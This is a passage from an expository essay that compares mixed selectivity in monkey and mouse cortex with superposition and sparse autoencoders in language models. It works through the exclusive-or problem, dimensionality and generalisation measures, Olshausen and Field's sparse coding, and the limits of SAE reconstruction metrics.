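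So the usual test for selectivity can miss information that a population of neurons carries. Rigotti and colleagues also argued that mixed responses make the information more useful. The simplest example is the exclusive-or problem.

### Exclusive-or

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. The smell suggests that that kind of fruit is safe, so the mouse should eat the fruit it finds if it matches the smell and refuse it otherwise. Let a be 1 if the smell is strawberry and 0 if it is banana, and let b be 1 if the fruit found is a strawberry and 0 if it is a banana. The mouse should refuse the fruit when exactly one of a and b is 1.

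Suppose one cell fires at rate a and another at rate b, and a downstream cell triggers refusal when

$$w_a a + w_b b > \theta .$$

The downstream cell must stay silent when both are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must respond when only one of them is 1, so w_a and w_b must each be greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ. But the cell must also stay silent when both are 1, which requires the sum to be no greater than θ. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

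Now add a third cell that fires only when a and b are both 1, so that its rate is the product ab. The readout a + b − 2ab solves the problem, with a threshold of one half:

| a | b | Third cell (ab) | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In activity space, the cells for a and b place the four cases at the corners of a flat square. The two cases that call for refusal are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The third cell lifts one corner out of the plane, which turns the square into a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can then separate any corners from the rest. A third cell that simply fired at a + b would not help, because it would tilt the square without bending it. The three neurons in the introductory example of coloured bars have the same limitation. Each neuron's response is the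 sum of a colour effect and an orientation effect, so no weighted sum of their rates can separate red vertical and green horizontal bars from the rest.

With two yes-or-no variables, a readout of a and b can follow 14 of the 16 possible response rules, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With three variables, a readout of pure cells can follow only 104 of the 256 possible rules, and the share keeps falling as variables are added. Most rules that depend on several variables at once therefore need something like the third cell.

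### Counting what a readout can do

Rigotti and colleagues turned this into a measure of dimensionality. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign a yes or a no to each of 24 conditions. They estimated how many of these a linear readout of the recorded cells could reproduce on fresh trials. Calling that number N, they defined the dimensionality as

$$d = \log_2 N .$$

Testing on new trials matters because noise also pushes points out of a plane. A readout can benefit from an accidental displacement in the trials used to fit it, but that benefit disappears on new trials.

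A population of cells that each follow a single variable can reach at most 8 on this measure. A variable with k values spreads its points over at most k − 1 dimensions, so the task contributes one and each of the two objects contributes three. The readout's adjustable threshold adds one more. Simulated cells of this kind, with as much noise as the real ones, stayed below 8, while the real population approached 24, the maximum for 24 conditions.

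The figure of 24 comes from a population that Rigotti and colleagues assembled from separate sessions, because the experimenters had not recorded all the cells at once. They also enlarged the population beyond 237 cells by reusing recordings with the objects relabelled, so that a real cell's response to A, for example, served as an artificial cell's response to B. They checked that this added no spurious dimensions, but the top of the curve is an extrapolation. The gap between 8 and 24 is still large despite these qualifications.

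Rigotti and colleagues ruled out another way a population could reach 24 dimensions, in which each cell responds to just one condition. Too many cells were active in each condition, and removing the most selective ones made little difference.

Rigotti and colleagues then looked at the monkeys' mistakes. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task, so the analysis used the 12 conditions of the recall task and the 121 cells with enough error trials. The dimensionality of the neural responses was close to its maximum of 12 when the monkeys answered correctly, and significantly lower when they made errors. Yet a decoder fitted to correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten what they saw. The researchers then split each cell's response into an additive part, which was the sum of separate effects, and a nonlinear part,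 which was the remainder. The drop in dimensionality remained after they removed the additive part but disappeared after they removed the nonlinear part.

The loss of dimensions on error trials is better evidence that the mixing matters than the decoding results alone, because it connects the mixing to behaviour. It is still a correlation, since nobody restored the missing dimensions to see whether the monkey would then answer correctly. A lapse of attention could have disturbed the mixing and separately caused the error, and Rigotti and colleagues suggest that influences outside the task may have upset the mixture. In Hu and colleagues' terms, Rigotti and colleagues showed that the mixed code was represented and gave some reason to think that the monkey used it.

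### The cost, and a geometry in between

Giving every combination of variables its own cell can make a readout generalize poorly. Suppose each of the four combinations of a and b has its own cell, and someone trains a readout to detect a using only cases where b is 0. The readout learns weights for the two cells that respond in those cases. When b is 1, only the other two cells respond, and the readout has learned no weights for them. With one cell for a and another for b, the same training would also have worked for cases where b is 1, because the cell for a responds the same way whatever b is.

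Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, list this loss of generalisation as one of two drawbacks of nonlinear mixing. The other is that mixing can make a population more sensitive to noise, since small changes in firing rate may correspond to quite different conditions. The number of neurons required also limits how much a brain can mix. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce 2²⁰ combinations, so mixing them all would take more than a million neurons. If the variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, Tye and colleagues calculate that 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰, or 2,048, neurons would be enough. They suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables to mix at a given moment.

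Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured both sides of this trade-off. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for only two of the pictures. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four pictures at once. The monkeys worked out that there were two sets of rules, which the paper calls contexts. After a switch, once they had seen the change for one picture, they did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules.

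Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. One division is by context, one by reward and one by the correct action, while most correspond to nothing in particular. For each division the researchers asked two questions of the 1,378 neurons they had recorded in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and in two prefrontal areas:

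- **Can a linear decoder learn the division from examples of all eight conditions?** Its average accuracy over the 35 divisions is the shattering dimensionality, which is high when a readout can split the conditions in many different ways.
- **If the decoder learns from only some of the conditions, does it work on the others?** For example, it might learn to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials and then face unrewarded ones. Its accuracy there is the cross-condition generalisation performance.

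A population of purely tuned cells should generalise well but split the conditions in fewer ways, and a population with randomly mixed responses should do the opposite. The recorded populations did fairly well at both. Just before a new picture appeared, decoders for the context and reward of the previous trial generalised in all three areas. Average accuracy over all 35 divisions of the conditions, called shattering dimensionality, was 0.70 in the hippocampus and about 0.75 in the two prefrontal areas (chance is 0.5). To test whether purely tuned cells could produce this, the researchers placed eight simulated conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until generalisation matched the recordings. In 100 attempts for each area, the simulation never reached the shattering dimensionality of the real cells.

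The exclusive-or example shows how both can be possible. Suppose the third cell fires at κab, so that κ is its rate when a and b are both 1. A readout for a, trained where b is 1, gives each cell a weight equal to the difference in its rate between a = 1 and a = 0. The readout computes a plus κ times the third cell's rate, and its threshold, halfway between the two cases, is (1 + κ²)/2. Where b is 0, the third cell is silent and the sum is 1 when a is present, so the readout succeeds as long as κ is less than 1. It works at κ = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.625, but fails at κ = 2, where the threshold is 2.5. At κ = 0.5, exclusive-or can still be read out as a + b − 4 × (third cell's rate), but the weight of 4 also multiplies any noise in that cell. A slightly bent square can therefore support both kinds of readout if the noise is low enough.

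Measuring generalisation also showed differences that ordinary decoding missed. Shortly after a picture appeared, a decoder could read the context from one of the prefrontal areas with an accuracy of about 0.9, but generalisation there was at chance. The information was present, but not in a form that generalised. Before trials on which the monkeys made errors, generalisation for context was lower in all three areas, while ordinary decoding showed no significant change. Errors accompanied a loss of dimensionality in the experiment by Rigotti and colleagues and a loss of generalisation in this one, and in both a standard decoder would have shown little change.

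Researchers have since applied the measure to human recordings. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained on a person's neurons to tell whether that person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen. A score that far below 0.5 means the neurons used a similar axis with left and right swapped, so a low score does not always mean that two codes are unrelated.

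Artificial networks can also have this in-between geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, only those two generalised significantly better than chance in the last hidden layer, but a decoder could read almost any of the 35, with an average accuracy of 0.96. A successful probe for one of the other 33 would have found a distinction the network was never trained to make.

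### Mixing at different stages of learning

The high dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues measured may be specific to a stage of learning or a kind of task. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons from two macaques, starting with the first session of a new task (*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, 2026). The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus, then a square or a diamond. Blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward and the other two pairings did not, so predicting the reward was an exclusive-or problem. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away early on trials that would bring no reward.

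At first the neurons responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination, and a decoder could read all three. Over about five weeks, colour and shape became harder to read, while the combination stayed as easy as before. The decoder's average accuracy across all possible divisions of the stimuli also fell. The neurons moved towards what the researchers call minimal selectivity, in which they respond strongly only to the combination that predicts the reward. When the researchers introduced two new colours under the same rules, the population at first coded the old and new colours differently. With training, it came to code both sets along a common axis.

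Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a high-dimensional code helps while an animal is still learning which rule applies, and that a low-dimensional code works better once it knows. They think earlier results differed because the monkeys in those studies had learned tasks in parts or in alternating blocks, where a variable might stop mattering and then matter again. This seems plausible, but the two groups used different tasks and animals, so nobody has yet shown that the training made the difference. The result does show that a brain solving exclusive-or need not keep mixing its inputs in every possible way, and that after enough practice its cells can come to encode mainly the combination the task requires.

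### Superposition is a different kind of mixing

AI researchers also found units with mixed responses. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which the neurons of a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. The usual explanation is superposition, in which mixing saves space, whereas the neuroscientists' theory is that mixing makes new readouts possible.

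Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can occur by training very small networks on invented data. Each input x was a list of features, most of them zero most of the time. The network had to squeeze the list into a shorter one, h, and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} h + b).$$

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. One version had 20 features and only 5 numbers in h. When the features were always active, the network represented the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap.

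The overlap began with pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Suppose two features share one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the network rebuilds the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the input (0, 0.6) gives h = −0.6, and the network rebuilds both perfectly. If both features are active at those values, h is 0.2 and the network returns (0.2, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.6). But if each feature is active one time in 20, independently of the other, both are active only one time in 400, so the network can store two features in one number with few errors.

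In this theory, h is always the plain sum of its parts. The overlap causes interference, which the network tolerates because the features rarely occur together. Nonlinear mixing departs from the sum, and the departure is what makes exclusive-or possible. Superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions, whereas the cell for a-and-b gives two variables a third dimension. One can tell the two apart by averaging the activity x in each of the four cases and computing

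$$\delta = x_{11} - x_{10} - x_{01} + x_{00},$$

where the subscripts give the values of a and b. If the two variables simply add, δ is zero however much their directions overlap. In the exclusive-or example with the third cell, δ has a length of κ and points along that cell's axis.

Examining one polysemantic neuron alone cannot show which kind of code it belongs to, if either. Two neurons can represent two features without interference if one responds to the features' sum and the other to their difference, so both neurons are mixed but need no superposition. Mixed selectivity and polysemantic neurons are related, as He and colleagues said, but finding that a neuron responds to several things does not show why it does.

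Real models very probably contain nonlinear mixing, because their MLP layers are well suited to producing it. A model neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when a and b are both 1 and 0 otherwise, just like the third cell in the exclusive-or example. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks could also compute with features in superposition, at least in simple cases such as taking absolute values. So nonlinear mixing and superposition can occur in the same layer, even if later work explains language-model neurons with less superposition than people assumed.

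### What a sparse autoencoder makes of combinations

The sparsity penalty affects how an SAE treats combinations. Suppose a and b are independent and each is present half the time, so that all four cases are equally likely. Suppose also that the model represents them in the simplest way, as a flat square with one direction for each. The SAE could learn one entry for a and one for b, or it could learn separate entries for a alone, b alone and the two together. Both dictionaries rebuild the activity perfectly, but they need different numbers of active entries:

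| Case | Entries for a and b | Entries for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 1 |
| b only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0.75** |

The dictionary of combinations is sparser, but its advantage is smaller under the penalty in the standard training loss, which adds up the strengths of the entries instead of counting them. If the directions for a and b are at right angles and each has a length of one, their sum has a length of √2, so the single entry for both needs a strength of about 1.41. The average penalty is then 0.85 for the dictionary of combinations and 1 for the dictionary with separate entries for a and b. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the combinations, and neither a nor b has an entry of its own.

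*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same incentive, citing Wattenberg and Viégas, and gives the example of an SAE that learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". The incentive matters most for things that often occur together. If a and b are each present 5% of the time, independently, the average number of active entries falls only from 0.1 to 0.0975, and the SAE needs an extra entry to achieve that. Dictionary size is also limited. Representing 20 independent factors takes 20 entries, while representing all their combinations would take about a million. We should therefore expect an SAE to learn only some combinations, mainly common ones.

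*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested part of this on artificial data with four known features. An SAE with four entries recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently. This is only partly reassuring, because the SAE had no spare entry that could represent a combination, unlike the SAEs that researchers train on real models. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, even the four-entry SAE merged them. In the paper's example, an entry for the word "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S", and the entry for "starts with S" then does not activate on that word. The "starts with S" entry appears to be a general feature, but it has gaps that the passages activating it most strongly would not reveal.

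Even in synthetic data, it can be hard to say which features are the true ones. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes an experiment designed to detect SAEs learning combinations of features instead of the underlying features. In the comments, one of its authors agreed with a critic that the first dataset's true features were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not really learned combinations there.

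Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with mixed cells. A cell that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward counts as mixed, but Kaufman and colleagues point out that it may be pure if described in terms of the value of an action. Calling "red triangle" a combination likewise assumes that the model uses colour and shape as its variables. If the model has learned a road sign, "red triangle" may well be one of those variables. After macaques learned exclusive-or, their cells mainly encoded the combination, so a dictionary with separate entries for colour and shape would have described the cells badly. The dimensionality of the population doesn't depend on which variables the experimenter uses to describe it, once the experimenter has decided which trials count as the same condition.

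A dictionary of combinations also changes the geometry. Each case except "neither" has its own active entry, which is the orderly arrangement that Rigotti and colleagues ruled out for the prefrontal cortex. A probe trained to detect a from these entries, using only inputs without b, will fail on inputs with b, for the reason given earlier. The same probe would have generalised perfectly on the model's own activity, which formed a flat square. So researchers who measured generalisation on SAE features could conclude that a model lacks an abstract representation of a when it has one.

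The factors are still recoverable in this example, because the entry for a and b together points along the sum of their separate directions. Leask and colleagues, cited in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used this by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. They could often approximate one entry as a sparse mixture of more basic ones.

Now suppose the model has computed the combination, so its activity includes a third neuron for a-and-b. The SAE may again learn three entries, one each for a alone, b alone and both. They will be active on the same inputs as before, so anyone who labels them from their top passages will write the same three labels. But the first model has only stored two facts, while the second has also done the step that makes exclusive-or available to later layers. The two models differ only in the direction of the entry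 for both, which in the second model has a part that no sum of the other two directions can supply.

An SAE may also lose the computed part altogether. Suppose the third neuron responds weakly, with κ = 0.2, and the SAE has only two entries, one for a and one for b. Over the four cases, its squared error is 0.04 out of a total squared activity of 4.04, so it captures 99% of the squared activity. But its rebuilt points lie on a flat square, and no linear readout can get exclusive-or from them. The reconstruction term measures how much activity is lost, and the part of a code that makes a new readout possible can be small. Researchers can catch a loss that matters by putting the rebuilt activity back into the model and checking whether its predictions get worse.

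SAEs avoid the error of discarding neurons with mixed responses, because they are trained on the activity of every neuron in the layer. Researchers can still make a similar selection later if they publish only the features with clear labels, but they could change that reporting habit.

The other half of the lesson is that mixing may be part of the computation, and SAEs handle this less well. They are designed to undo mixing, which is right for superposition, where features only add. When the mixing is nonlinear, an SAE lists cases without explaining what the model gained by combining them. Researchers who have the model can look for that gain directly. They can write texts for the four combinations of two properties, compute δ from the model's activity, and check whether a probe trained on half of the cases works on the other half. They can then do what Rigotti and colleagues could not do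 in a monkey, which is to remove δ from the activity whenever both properties are present and see whether the model still gives the right answers.

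## Visual cortex and sparse autoencoders: learning the features instead of choosing them

The experimenters who recorded from the motor and prefrontal cortex decided in advance which variables to test. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field instead let a computer find the features in photographs. Most of these features resembled the oriented receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped in cats. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use nearly the same mathematics, so researchers don't have to pick the variables in advance, though they still have to make other choices. An SAE also leaves part of a model's activity unexplained, often more than the usual scores indicate.

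### Sparse coding of natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of one pixel, each φ_i is a pattern of light and dark, and a_i is how strongly that pattern contributes to the patch. The patterns are the same for every patch, while the strengths change. Training looked for patterns that kept this cost low:

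$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalises activity, with λ setting the penalty's weight and σ a fixed scale. One version used S(x) = log(1 + x²). If σ is 1, two patterns at strength 1 give a penalty of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A single pattern at strength 1.41 has the same total squared activity but gives a penalty of log 3, or about 1.10. The penalty therefore favours describing each patch with a few patterns.

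Another version used the absolute value of x, which is essentially the penalty in the SAE's training loss. The two methods differ mainly in how they find the strengths. Olshausen and Field adjusted them separately for each patch until the loss stopped falling, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one step.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns had become small oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and to a limited range of widths. They then mapped each unit's receptive field using single spots, as a physiologist would map a cell's. The results resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, the cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) that have separate regions for light and dark. The units' fields were about 1.3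 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells. Principal component analysis, which has no sparsity term, produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly did not resemble any known receptive fields in the cortex.

Olshausen and Field gave their program no information about orientation, which Hubel and Wiesel had discovered by accident, but they still made decisions. They filtered the photographs first, because broad, smooth changes in brightness dominate natural scenes and would have received most of the weight in the squared error. They also knew what receptive fields in V1 looked like, so they could tell whether the method had worked. Someone who trains a dictionary on a layer of a language model has no known set of features to check it against.

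The program also learned from photographs, not from recordings of neurons. The result shows that a sparse code for natural images is enough to produce filters like those of simple cells, but not whether the brain gets them that way. In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions, the arrangement SAEs normally use.

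### How much of V1 was missing

Despite this success, Olshausen argued in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004) that neuroscientists did not understand most of what V1 does. He and Field published the 85% estimate, which is the product of two rough figures, in an article the next year.

Olshausen first estimated the share of cells that researchers had adequately sampled. Electrodes miss cells with small spikes, perhaps 5 to 10% of the total. Experimenters miss another 5 to 10% that do not respond to their stimuli, and 50 to 60% that seldom fire. Allowing for overlap, he put the sampled share at a "generous" 40%. He took the standard models to explain 30 to 40% of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying these shares gives 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

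Simple stimuli made models of V1 cells look better than they were. Most experiments used bars, spots and gratings, and researchers could not test every possible image, since even a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ versions. Olshausen and his colleagues mapped the receptive fields of V1 cells in anaesthetised cats and used the maps to predict the same cells' responses to film clips. For most cells, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was well below 0.5, so the map accounted for less than a quarter of the variance. Olshausen also wondered whether the textbook categories of V1 cells were real or came from testing the cells with bars.

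The 85% is a rough figure. It counts every unsampled cell as not understood, and it measures only the failure of models that predict a cell's activity from the image alone. Olshausen cites an experiment in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population accounted for 80% of the variance in a cell's response. No receptive field map could have predicted that part of the response.

His worry about sampling has held up well. Saskia de Vries, who co-led a survey of the mouse visual cortex at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, told Technology Networks that earlier studies had described their cells correctly, but that those cells were a very small fraction of the whole. Most cells were less specific and responded more variably.

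### Sparse features in a language model

The founding result for language models came from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Many of the neurons were polysemantic. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers recorded the MLP's activity on 8 billion tokens and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features to reconstruct it. They chose SAEs over the more powerful search methods of classical sparse coding partly because SAEs could handle that much data, and partly because a stronger method might find features that the model itself could not access.

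The researchers looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held it at its highest value, the model produced Arabic script.

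To see whether this was typical, one author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team drew examples evenly from 11 bands of activation strength, so that no unit was judged only on its strongest activations, and scored each band for how well it fitted the overall description of the unit. They considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what the unit represented.

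Drawing examples from every band improves on reading only the top passages, and it showed that the descriptions fitted the weaker bands less well than the stronger ones. The comparison with neurons is less decisive than it looks from the scores. Only one rater did the scoring, and the team had left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never activated. The dictionary also has eight times as many units as the layer has neurons, so its units can be narrower, which makes them easier to describe.

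The SAE also found a distinction that few experimenters would have thought to test, in strings written in base64, which represents any computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One feature responded mostly to the letters in these strings and another mostly to the digits. A third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded especially to a token that decodes to six spaces. It was responding to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Training found this feature without anyone choosing a variable, but the researchers still had to think of decoding the strings to understand it.

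In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only 12 million were alive, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The rest were dead, meaning they had not activated once in 10 million tokens. Gao's team at OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 and reduced the dead share to 7%, partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by training dead features to help reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

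### What researchers can do with a model

Olshausen's complaints about V1 make a useful checklist for language models. Bricken and colleagues could record all 512 neurons, so they did not risk missing quiet ones, including any that were active on only one token in a million. Each of their 8 billion samples was an exact measurement of the whole layer, with no trial-to-trial noise to average away, whereas Rigotti and colleagues had to assemble their population from separate sessions.

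Interventions on the model are also exact. To test the Arabic feature, the researchers subtracted only its contribution from the layer's activity, then ran the rest of the model. Physiologists can silence or stimulate cells, but they can rarely change one pattern of activity across a population without changing anything else.

In V1, less than 5% of the excitatory input to the layer that receives signals from the eyes comes from the thalamus, which relays those signals, and most of the rest comes from other cortical cells. In a model, researchers can also read off the strength of every connection. Bricken and colleagues used the output weights to estimate which tokens each feature promoted, and because their model had only one layer, no later layers could alter a feature's effect.

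Researchers can give a language model as many inputs as they like, but they can still test only a tiny sample of the possible ones. As with images, they have to decide what goes into that sample. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on passages of 64 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10³⁰⁰ such passages. Because of the 64-token limit, the training data also left out how GPT-4 represents the end of a long document.

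An SAE can bring back some of the sampling problem that full access to the neurons had removed. Features that rarely activate provide few examples to learn from, just as cells that rarely fired gave physiologists little to record. A dead feature is unused capacity in the SAE, not the equivalent of a missed cell. But a concept too rare for the SAE to learn as a feature will end up in the part of the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

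### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers usually report an SAE's reconstruction error as a share of the variance in the model's activity. Gao and colleagues found that this share fell steadily as they enlarged the dictionary, but apparently not towards zero. Their formula for GPT-4 includes a floor that depends only on k, the number of features active at once:

$$\text{floor}(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

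If k is 128, the floor is about 0.18, so on this extrapolation even an enormous dictionary would miss about 18% of the variance. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the floor as variance that no dictionary can capture at that level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor might come from noise in the activity, or from structure that a sparse sum of directions does not fit.

A missing 18% could be trivial or crucial for what the model does. To find out, researchers put the rebuilt activity back into the model and measure how much its loss rises. The loss averages −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A common score is the loss recovered:

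$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

L_model is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the SAE inserted, and L_zero is the loss with the activity set to zero. The score makes an SAE look better than it is when L_zero is very high. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. Setting it to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction gives a much lower loss.

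Gao and colleagues suggested a more natural yardstick: how much training compute would a model need to reach the same loss? An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, that zeroing a layer raises this to 12, and that inserting an SAE raises it only to 2.13. The loss recovered is (12 − 2.13)/(12 − 2), or about 99%. Now suppose that the loss of models in this family depends on training compute C as

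$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.1},$$

where C₀ is the compute used for this model. A model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.26, which is also 2.13. So the SAE has set the model back by as much as a tenfold cut in training, even though it recovers 99% of the loss.

The real figures for GPT-4 were similar. By the usual measure, the 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Converting loss to equivalent training compute requires the losses of several smaller models trained the same way, which outside researchers often lack, and an average over all text cannot show which abilities declined most.

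These figures also aren't directly comparable with the earlier Anthropic result. Bricken and colleagues reported that 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss and 131,072 recovered 94.5%. Their baseline damaged the model much less, because zeroing the MLP in a one-layer transformer leaves the rest of the model working. They also warned against reading 79% as the share of the layer explained, since each further gain might take many more features.

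*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) follows the core protocol of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, which still reports the flattering score, loss recovered against a zero baseline, alongside the plain increase in loss. The plain increase is more informative, but readers need to know how much a given increase matters for that model.

Variance explained can be even more misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the effect of massive activations, unusually large values that appear in a few entries of a model's activity at certain tokens, often the first one. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put between 70 and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that gets this direction right will score well whatever it does with the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance, and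 the SAE rebuilds that part almost perfectly, then

$$\text{share missed overall} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{share missed elsewhere}.$$

In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w was about 0.0011. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across models, their standard SAEs missed 12 to 33% of that variance. Their dictionaries were fairly small, with four times as many features as the activity has dimensions, so larger ones would probably miss less. The effect also varies among SAEs released by other groups. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall error, while in some others, rescaling the activity had already removed much of the problem.

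Delisle and Tan addressed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the error elsewhere by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Olshausen and Field filtered their photographs in 1996 for much the same reason, to keep whatever varied most from dominating the squared error.

An SAE's 80 or 90% of variance explained, compared with 30 to 40% for V1, doesn't show that researchers understand the language model better. The V1 models had to predict a cell's activity from the image, whereas an SAE gets the activity itself and only has to rebuild it. For a fairer comparison, someone would label each feature, use the labels to predict how strongly the features respond to a new passage of text, and rebuild the activity from those predictions. Bricken and colleagues considered such a test and estimated that a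 straightforward version with 100,000 features would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens at 2023 prices. The score would almost certainly be lower than an SAE's usual one, because every mistake in a label would add to the error.

### Dictionaries for brain recordings

Neuroscientists have also taken dictionary methods back to the brain. In March 2025 a group at Harvard published a method called DUNL, short for Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning, which Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes as a family of sparse autoencoders for neural recordings. It treats a neuron's average activity over time as a sum of short response shapes:

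$$r(t) \approx \sum_k \sum_j a_{kj}\, h_k(t - t_{kj})$$

Each h_k is the shape of the response to one kind of event, t_kj is a time at which the event occurs, and a_kj is the strength of the response at that time. Sparsity keeps the number of events low. An SAE for a language model usually breaks up the activity of a whole layer on one token, whereas DUNL can break up the activity of one neuron on one trial.

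This matters for cells with mixed responses, such as the dopamine neurons that respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how much it stands out. An ordinary tuning curve averages over trials and adds the two responses together, while DUNL separated them into different components. The group also used DUNL on responses to whisker movements and to irregular puffs of odour. Someone normally still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are really the ones the brain uses. Bricken and colleagues could subtract one component and rerun their model on the same input, but the Harvard researchers can't check as easily.

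### Where the choices went

An SAE removes the choice that caused trouble in motor cortex research, because researchers don't have to decide before collecting the data which variable matters, such as the direction of a movement or the topic of a passage. But they still choose how to penalise activity, how large to make the dictionary and what to call the features, and each choice can change what they report.

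Olshausen and Field tried three penalty functions and got similar patterns from all of them. The choice of penalty seems to matter more in language models. Delisle and Tan took an SAE for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that already allowed only 64 active features per token, and added a penalty on their total strength. The number of active features and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. But among the 50 features that mattered most for the model's predictions, the share that a separate training run also found rose from 6% to 95%. A researcher comparing the two SAEs by the usual scores would have missed that most of the first one's important features were unrepeatable.

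The number of active features matters even when the penalty stays the same. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active features made them harder to describe with simple patterns of tokens. Up to a point, it also helped individual features match properties that the researchers had listed in advance, such as sentiment or language. Which setting is better depends on what the features are for.

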